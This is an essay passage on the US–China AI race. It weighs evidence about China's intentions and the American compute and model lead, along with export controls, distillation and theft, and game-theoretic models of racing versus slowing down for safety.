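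The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is an even clearer error, because it can be measured. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1958 a US National Intelligence Estimate projected that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961 the United States had satellite photographs of Soviet launch sites, and a new estimate gave a figure of 10 to 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had four, while the United States had several dozen.

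The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build, but politicians read it as a forecast of what the Soviet Union would build. People make the same mistake about China if they treat its ability to pursue superintelligence as proof that it is doing so. Belief in a missile gap that did not exist also had consequences. The United States then deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union, which had been far behind, built up its own force and had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans by about 1970.

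These two cases are not a fair sample, because people remember false alarms that led to something large. American intelligence also made the opposite mistake when it estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. The closest historical test of the first premise may be biological weapons, which President Nixon renounced in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme into the largest ever built. The United States slowed down and its rival did not, as the premise predicts. But the Soviet Union gained little from its lead, which is some evidence that a lead is not always decisive.

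AI also differs from all of these cases because outsiders can see more of it. Anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models, so China's AI industry is clearly real. Beijing's intentions are harder to see, and intentions were what Americans got wrong about Germany in the 1940s and about Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

### How the race story took hold in Washington

American officials formed their view of China's intentions partly from intelligence and partly from companies that had something to gain. According to Transformer, Washington began to fear losing an AI race when China released its national AI plan in 2017. That same year, according to The New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

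Other companies soon used the story too. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The software company Palantir and the data company Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case.

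The argument took its present form under President Biden. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that America was unprepared, and in October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT appeared that November, many officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would have a lasting advantage. These beliefs turned a general rivalry into a race to reach AGI first.

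The Trump administration still treated AI as a race with China but changed the policy. Several of its officials doubted that AGI was close, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China can be a way to win. The chipmaker Nvidia called export controls misguided, while Anthropic wanted them tightened. In its comments on the administration's action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

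The story may still be true. A company can profit from a true warning, and Transformer accepts that some of the people repeating this one sincerely believe it. But a hundred executives warning about China should not count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence. And if the same premise can justify both selling chips to China and withholding them, it can't settle what to do without much more argument.

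Amodei's position invites the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Controls that hold back DeepSeek clearly help Anthropic, though Amodei was making much the same argument about China in 2024, well before Anthropic took the lead.

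Talk of a race with China may also make China less likely to stop. The first line of the 2025 action plan says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

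### How bad would a Chinese lead be?

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he says the harm of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". In his view, Amodei goes from saying that China is authoritarian and might take the lead to warning of military domination, without explaining the steps in between. A country could be ahead in language models and behind in robots, cyber defence or the use of AI in factories, and it could lose its lead within a month. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one country can do to another. For example, China would have a serious advantage if it could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, however the two countries' models ranked.

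He also objects that better models do not produce drones, because somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move everything to the battlefield. This is true, but for drones it may count against his conclusion, because China already makes most of the world's small drones and the United States lacks the factories. A modest Chinese lead in software could therefore be worth more than an American lead of the same size.

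Anthropic's 2026 paper on AI leadership tries to fill in some of the missing steps. It argues that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead, and describes two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, as summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Washington tightens its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the bad one, Chinese companies have nearly caught up, Beijing expands AI surveillance and repression, Huawei's data centres win customers around the world, and the close race weakens safety standards.

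These harms are plausible, but most do not depend on China being ahead. Beijing can watch its own citizens with models that are a year behind the best, so an American lead would do little to protect them. Huawei's data centres would win customers by being cheap and good enough. Racing itself erodes safety standards, so it would be odd to count that erosion as a reason to race. Military domination is therefore the main harm that would require China to lead, not just to have capable AI, and it is also the hardest to show in advance.

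An uncontrolled AI system would harm everybody, whoever built it. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but assuming that it will obey the Chinese state when he writes about China. The two positions are consistent, because Amodei fears both a careless rival that loses control of AI and a competent one that keeps it. The weakness in his argument is that fear of a careless rival favours racing only if American companies are more careful, and his evidence that AI is becoming dangerous is an incident at OpenAI and milder ones across the industry, including at Anthropic. "Carefully preventing" these risks is a fair description of what he wants American companies to do, but a generous one of what they had done by September 2026.

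Being first may also fail to keep the technology from China. One reply collected in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* is that China and several other countries could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately. Another is that they would probably lack the chips to run them at scale. If theft is that easy, an American company that rushes to finish a dangerous model also makes it possible for China to get that model sooner.

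### Weighing the two dangers

One can believe all of Amodei's fears about China and still think that slowing down is right, because the third premise is a comparison. Slowing is better when

(cut in the risk of catastrophe) × (harm from catastrophe) > (rise in the chance of a rival lead) × (harm from a rival lead).

Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down reduces the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6% but raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 30%. The first change is 4 percentage points and the second is 20, so slowing down is better only if a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead.

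Whether a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead depends on what each term covers. If a catastrophe means human extinction and a Chinese lead means some lost markets and a weaker position over Taiwan, the ratio is far more than five. If a Chinese lead means a permanent worldwide dictatorship, some people would put the ratio close to one. Most of the disagreement is about how likely the milder kind of Chinese lead is to turn into a dictatorship. If a permanent dictatorship would be exactly as bad as a catastrophe, and a Chinese lead that did not end in one would do no harm, then with the numbers above, slowing is better as long as fewer than one Chinese lead in five would end that way. Bauschard's missing steps therefore matter, because someone who thinks the chance is 5% and someone who thinks it is 50% should reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about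 everything else.

The inequality can mislead if the risk of catastrophe covers only American companies. It also has to include the risk from a careless rival, which grows as that rival becomes likelier to lead. These figures, again invented, show one way of arriving at the 10% and the 6%:

| | Racing | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that China leads | 10% | 30% |
| Risk of catastrophe if an American company leads | 9.7% | 3% |
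| Risk of catastrophe if a Chinese company leads | 13% | 13% |
| Overall risk of catastrophe | 10% | 6% |

If Chinese developers are more reckless, and the risk under their lead is 25%, the overall risk becomes 11.2% with racing and 9.6% with slowing down. Slowing down then removes only 1.6 percentage points of risk, so it is justified only if a catastrophe would be more than 12.5 times as bad as a Chinese lead. If the risk under a Chinese lead were 33%, slowing down would not reduce the overall risk at all. The claim that Chinese developers are careless therefore strengthens the case for racing more than it first appears to, and it deserves better evidence than it usually gets.

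The inequality leaves out the benefits that a delay would postpone, which count against slowing, and the risk that racing leads to war. In a 2025 report that Bauschard cites, FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. That risk comes with trying to win by a large margin, so it counts against both racing and the chip controls that Amodei hopes will widen the lead.

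How much a slowdown reduces the risk also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose American companies give up only part of their lead. The chance of a Chinese lead rises from 10% to 12%, and the few months they gain reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Slowing is then better if a catastrophe is more than twice as bad as a Chinese lead, which is an easier test than the original one. But nine-tenths of the risk of catastrophe would remain. Lifland makes this objection to Amodei's plan. He thinks that it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long, so the United States would probably need China's cooperation.

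## How big the American lead is and how much of it could be given up

Lifland's objection is about months of lead, but the United States is much further ahead in chips than in models, and may not be ahead in putting AI to use. Astral Codex Ten divides the race into three levels: the compute that companies train models on, the models themselves, and the applications people build with them. Someone who says America must not lose its lead could mean any of the three, but slower research would directly shorten only the lead in models.

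That lead is also the shortest. In November 2026 Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. These estimates depend on which models and test scores are compared, but the gap seems to have changed little in almost two years. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's new model was comparable to American ones trained six months to a year earlier. In late November 2026 Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might reach nine months as Washington tightened its controls, which is still within Wang's range.

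However, the same gap in months represents more progress when models improve faster. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, a six-month gap now represents as much progress as a one-year gap did then.

Estimates of the American lead in total compute range from about six to one to ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4, and Astral Codex Ten put the ratio at ten later that year. Wang puts it at seven for 2026. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), a Chinese account of a visit by American AI specialists to 14 Chinese labs, puts it at eight, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine. According to Huxiu, China's compute is two to three years behind America's, but its models are only six to eight months behind.

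Nobody has counted all these chips, but Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the number at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units, and from these estimated how much heat the buildings could shed and so how much power the computers inside could draw. They inferred from Huawei's sales figures which chips those probably were. Their estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip used as the standard unit. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000.

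Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as Huawei's Horinger site in China. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still be only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

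The race looks much closer when measured by data-centre power capacity instead of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts that capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of 2.3 to one. But much of it is not used for AI, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than American chips.

It isn't clear that the United States leads in using AI. Huxiu estimates that China was processing about 9 quadrillion tokens (word fragments that models read and write) a month in February 2026, more than twice as many as the main Western providers. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that wide use may matter more to the rest of Asia than who has the smartest model. But a token from a small, cheap model is worth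 less than one from a frontier model, and American companies are spending far more on capacity. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion this year, while Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years.

Armed forces keep most of their use of AI secret, so there is no good public figure for the gap in military AI. The best clue is compute, because it limits how many copies of a model each side can run.

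### Why slowing down might be affordable

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, considers pacing, which here means limiting the compute that companies use for research while they go on selling AI as before. Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and argues that the United States could do it without giving up too much of its lead, because America's real advantage is its chips, and slower research doesn't use those up. Parrack adds that pacing might slow overall progress only a little, since haste has already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

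The United States has about nine times China's compute, but no single company controls the national total. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The ratio depends on which companies are compared. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute last year as the start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Parrack guesses that 3.5 times the compute would make research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a company running many at once will try weaker ideas or try the same idea twice.

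The same square-root rule gives a rough estimate of how much a cap on research compute would slow a company down. A company that keeps a quarter of its research compute works at half speed, so it makes six months' progress in a year. How much of its lead it loses depends on how fast its Chinese rival is moving.

| Research compute kept | Research speed | Yearly change in lead if both companies now move equally fast | Yearly change in lead if the American company is now 1.9 times as fast |
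|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | none | +10.8 months |
| 50% | 71% | −3.5 months | +4.1 months |
| 25% | 50% | −6 months | −0.6 months |

If American companies are advancing 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, as Parrack estimates, a cap could cut American research compute by nearly three-quarters and hardly shrink the lead. If the two sides are advancing equally fast, the same cap would erase a lead of six to nine months in 12 to 18 months.

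Recent history fits the second case better. If American research were 1.9 times as fast, the American lead should have grown by most of a year every year, and it hasn't. But Parrack's figure describes two companies at equal capability, and a company that is behind can progress more easily by copying what the leader has worked out. So American companies may well be much faster at finding new ideas and still not pull away.

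Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap of this size in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute. The company in their example starts at 64%, so it would keep just under a quarter of the compute it had used for that research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. They think that is probably too short to prevent a disaster unless governments use the time to agree on something more lasting.

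In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei imagined a two-year American lead and suggested spending six months, or a quarter of it, on safety. A quarter of today's lead would be about two months, less than the extra year or two he now wants for alignment research.

Parrack also argues that the United States would be safe even if Chinese models caught up with American ones, because it could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to put several AI defenders against every attacker. If China spent half its compute on research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, where one unit is China's total compute). If four American companies each matched China's research, the United States would have 7 units left, or 14 times as much as China. Either ratio is reassuring if the models are equally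 good, but less so if China's are better, because nine copies of a model that can't find a flaw in a power grid's software may be no help against one that can.

### How a lead leaks

A lead is worth less if the rival can copy the leader's work. The cheapest way is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. The developer doesn't get the stronger model itself and still needs chips for the training, but it spends much less on working out how to produce such answers. Distillation is hard to stop because the questions can look like ordinary customers' questions. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei compared it to other cybersecurity problems, which companies manage but never fully solve. He noted that a distilled model tends to pick up the original's mannerisms, which might make it detectable, and that some companies hide their models'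 written reasoning so that rivals can't train on it.

Theft is a greater threat to the lead, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, has the whole model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight, and warns that the leading labs are not on track to protect themselves against a government's spies. On this view, a slowdown that gave companies time to secure their weights could make the lead shorter but more durable. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model widely, so theft would narrow the gap in model capability more than the gap in how widely AI is used.

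Methods also spread, both through espionage and legally. Huxiu reports that a DeepSeek technique for cutting part of a model's memory use by 93% spread through the Chinese industry within a year. DeepSeek had published the technique, so American companies could use it too.

In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of training on American models, a practice known as distillation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that analysts also attributed the narrowing gap to Chinese labs becoming more efficient. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the dispute is only over distilling other companies' models, which Amodei told ChinaTalk is against the terms of service. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reports that ByteDance has since set out a different strategy, in which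 it will rely on larger training runs and better data.

The extent of Chinese companies' copying matters because slowing American progress would also slow any Chinese progress that depends on it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *How to pace the US frontier* for a purely American slowdown, which would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less to steal. Suppose a third of Chinese progress comes from copying, and an American cap halves the speed of both American research and the copying. Chinese progress then falls by a sixth, and American companies lose four months of their lead in a year, instead of the six they would lose if Chinese progress didn't slow. This benefit would be delayed, because a company seven months behind would still have seven months of American work to copy before the slowdown affected it.

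### What chip export controls do

American export controls are meant to preserve the lead in compute. They ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and restrict sales of the machines that make them. In principle, the controls let the United States slow down without losing its lead, which is why Amodei wants the controls and a slowdown together. He told ChinaTalk that the United States can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding China back, and that only holding China back leaves more time to be careful.

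The controls have changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay just inside the limits of 2022, and Washington closed that loophole a year later. In December 2025 President Trump loosened the controls, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip from an older generation. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) explain in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* that the administration wanted American chipmakers to gain market share while American hardware stayed ahead. They would prefer a rule that protects the lead in total compute, because a buyer can make up for a limit on the quality of each chip by buying more chips.

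Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify the end users. Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

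Amodei used to worry less about rented chips than exported ones, because the owner can cut off a renter at any time, while chips in China can still be used to build new models. He expected export controls to prevent purchases on the scale of a million chips, but never expected them to stop the smuggling of tens of thousands.

There is now some technical evidence that Chinese companies have used export-controlled chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of Chinese models. Traces of a model's starting values survive training, and the lab searched for hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, Nvidia's newer, banned generation of chips, while the same companies' earlier models matched an older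 generation. The match shows which chips generated the starting values, but it only suggests that the same chips did the training. It also cannot show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented elsewhere.

People also disagree about whether the controls work in the long run. Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates a customer for Huawei. Huxiu compares Chinese AI labs to Toyota, which learned to build better cars more cheaply because it was short of resources, and then beat Detroit. It calculates that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as the usual scaling trends predict. But this figure comes from comparing China's models with its known chips, so distillation and unrecorded Blackwell chips would raise it just as efficiency would. It therefore can't show that the controls made Chinese engineers better.

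The evidence that controls restrict supply is stronger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much compute as Nvidia. June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate, 1% to 2% of American output in 2026. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

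These figures also weaken Nvidia's argument, at least for the next few years. Huawei has enough customers but too little memory, so another order would do little to raise its output. Over a longer period, the extra demand and money probably help. ByteDance has completed the first stage of training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, but companies presumably get better at using them with practice.

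Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but argued that the years that matter end in 2030 at the latest. If he is right about the timing, the export controls are worth having even if they eventually make Huawei stronger. But they would be a poor basis for a slowdown meant to last decades.

### How the lead could disappear

Parrack considers three ways the argument from compute could fail, one of which is that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. If a leading American company has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, a Chinese project that combined four companies of that size would have slightly more than any one American company. It would do research about 7% faster under the square-root rule, which is near parity, but the American company could not then accept a cap without falling further behind. Beijing has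 not yet made a concerted effort to pool compute, and it would have to coordinate chips scattered over many sites, few of them bigger than Horinger. Parrack suggests American companies might set their research spending at, for example, twice China's. That would let them speed up if China did, provided somebody could see what China was spending.

Export controls might also fail while American companies were going slowly. If China's compute doubled and America's stayed the same, America's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and its research advantage from 1.9 times to about 1.3 times. This could happen through policy as easily as through smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 computes about as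 fast as an H100, so three million of them would equal about 37 Horingers. Selling these chips while also slowing American companies would reduce the American lead in two ways.

The last possibility is that the United States accidentally slows down too much and notices too late. Compute gives it some protection, because a company that has moved chips from research to serving customers can move them back. If an American company fell three months behind and could then work 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival, it would catch up in a little over three months. But it might not reach that speed, because the rival would have the better model to help with its research. Washington might also be slow to notice. Anthropic recognised its own acceleration only after the fact, even with full access to its own records, and a Chinese company could keep its best model private.

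It would be safer for the United States to return to full speed while it is still ahead. If its lead is six to nine months, keeping three months in reserve would leave three to six months to give up. If the two sides now move equally fast, giving up that time would allow six months to a year of research on a quarter of the compute.

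## What kind of game the race is

A country that gives up part of its lead has to guess how its rival will respond, and the rival has to guess what that country will do next. Game theory studies choices like this, in which each side's best move can depend on the other's. People often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather slow down together than race each other. If they are right, neither side can rely on a promise to slow down unless somebody can enforce it. Whether they are right depends largely on how dangerous each side thinks racing is.

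### One set of payoffs, three games

Suppose two sides, A and B, each choose once whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's choice. If both make the same choice, they finish level and get 5 points each. If only one races, it gets ahead and gets 7 points, while the other gets 1. In a catastrophe, each side would lose 20 points, and each side that races adds 5 percentage points to the chance of one. On average, each side therefore loses 1 point if one side races and 2 if both do. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

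| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B slows, A gets 6 points by racing and 5 by slowing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A should race either way, and so should B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they end up with 3 points each when they could have had 5 each by slowing.

Now change only the risk that each racer adds:

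| A's payoff if | 5% per racer | 15% per racer | 25% per racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A races, B slows | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A slows, B races | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Both race | 3 | −1 | −5 |

At 15%, A does best by matching B, slowing if B slows (5 against 4) and racing if B races (−1 against −2). Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and who settle for a hare if they doubt one another. At 25%, A should slow even if B races, because the added danger from a second racer outweighs what A would gain by racing. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at 10%, and slowing becomes A's best choice whatever B does at 20%.

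Each game needs a different kind of agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, A has a reason to cheat even if it is certain that B will not, so an agreement needs penalties. A penalty of more than 1 point would stop A from cheating if B slowed down, but the penalty would have to exceed 3 points for A to slow down whatever B did.

In the stag hunt, A only needs enough confidence that B will slow down to do the same. When each racer adds 15% to the risk, A should slow if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to slow. The required confidence falls as racing gets more dangerous, from 80% when each racer adds 12% to 20% when each adds 18%. An agreement can then work without penalties if each side can see that the other is keeping to it.

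If each racer adds a 25% risk of losing control, both sides will slow down without an agreement, but only if both believe the figure. If A believes it and B thinks the figure is 5%, A will slow down and B will race. The most useful thing A could do then is share its evidence with B.

The stag hunt appears only because a side loses more by being left behind (4 points) than it gains by getting ahead (2 points). If the two were equal, the prisoner's dilemma would turn directly into the game in which both sides slow. If getting ahead mattered more, the middle game would be *chicken*, in which each side wants to race if the other slows and to slow if the other races. Amodei's case against a Chinese lead is mostly about the fear of being dominated, which fits a stag hunt. Companies competing for a market that Anthropic values at $30 trillion may care more about getting ahead.

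It is hard to tell from the companies' behaviour which game they are in. In September their leaders called for a common rule while the companies kept adding computing power. They would do this in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a stag hunt if they did not yet trust one another.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar sequence from a more detailed model of two states competing to build superintelligence. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses causes none, but is less likely to win. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas imply that both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. From 1.6 to 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above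 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser of a safe race still got 30% of the benefit, these thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The outcome can differ when one state is ahead. In one example, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. By the same formulas, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once the ratio passes about 1.4, but the state behind keeps racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and its rival tries to overtake it, which is what many people in Washington expect China to do.

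Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. These show growing concern, but not whether any government puts the ratio at 1 or at 10.

### How a narrow lead squeezes out safety

Real developers choose how careful to be, not just whether to race. In the precipice model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a *capability*, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of *safety* from 0 to 1. Its *score* is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

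A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and that team's AI works, the first team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds another team winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D.

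1. The leader chooses a level of safety, s.
2. To win, the second team must make up the gap by taking more risk, so it has to cut its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − D, so that is also its expected payoff.
3. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − enmity) × s.
4. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if s − D is greater than (1 − enmity) × s, which is the same as s being greater than D ÷ enmity.

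If the leader's safety level is above D ÷ enmity, the second team gains by undercutting it. The leader would rather cut its safety to that level than be overtaken, because it values winning at that level more than a win by a less careful rival. If D is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

Under the paper's rule, the top team's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The second team would then get 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by staying behind and about 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by undercutting, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team would get 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.3 by undercutting, so it would undercut. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and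 the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

A leader can therefore become safer by lengthening its lead or by making its rival less averse to losing, but pursuing one can undermine the other. American chip controls, for example, may lengthen the lead, but they may also make Beijing more hostile to an American win. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity grew from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would still be 0.4.

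Sharing the prize is one way to lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a rule to the model that the winner gives away part of its profits. If companies with an enmity of 1 pledged half the prize to causes they valued as highly as their own profits, they would behave as if their enmity were 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety would then rise from 0.2 to 0.4, or to 0.32 if the companies valued those causes only 60% as highly. An American promise to share AI's benefits with China could have a similar effect, but only if Beijing believed it.

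More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. If enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a newer model and finds that above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

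### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A low maximum means that skill matters little and taking risks matters a lot. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

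| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands gets only a slightly better chance of winning from a small cut in safety, and it bears the extra risk even when it would have won anyway. When the teams can see that they are close, the second one knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader has to give up safety to stay ahead. In the right-hand column, though, it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability than to know everyone's.

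In the model, knowing how capable a rival is makes the race more dangerous. An agreement that depends on the two sides watching each other requires each to know whether the other is keeping to a limit, which is a different kind of knowledge. The teams in the model can't make agreements, so the model leaves out any trust that information could build. In practice, though, it would be hard to learn whether a rival is complying without also learning how capable it is, because an inspector who counts a country's chips to check a limit also learns roughly how far the country could get by breaking it.

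### When regulation helps and when it hurts

Companies make many decisions about safety over the years, and each company can respond to what the others have done. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which players act safely or unsafely. Unsafe play costs less and is faster by a factor of s, but it brings a risk of a setback in which the player loses all its winnings. That risk grows with the share of unsafe moves. Some players always act safely, some never do, and others begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, players imitate those who are doing better.

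If everyone plays unsafely, they reach the final prize s times as fast but lose it if there is a setback. When that prize is close and much larger than the gains along the way, the players as a group do better if everyone plays safely whenever the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s.

But safe play may still fail to spread. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player who avoids a setback gets half the prize against another unsafe player and all of it against a safe one. If a player is equally likely to meet either kind, that is three times as much on average, and it comes s times as fast. Safe play then does better only when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3s).

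If unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

- Below 33%, unsafe play spreads and is also better for the group. Forcing everyone to be safe would do harm by delaying the benefits.
- Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off playing safely, but unsafe play spreads anyway. Regulation helps here.
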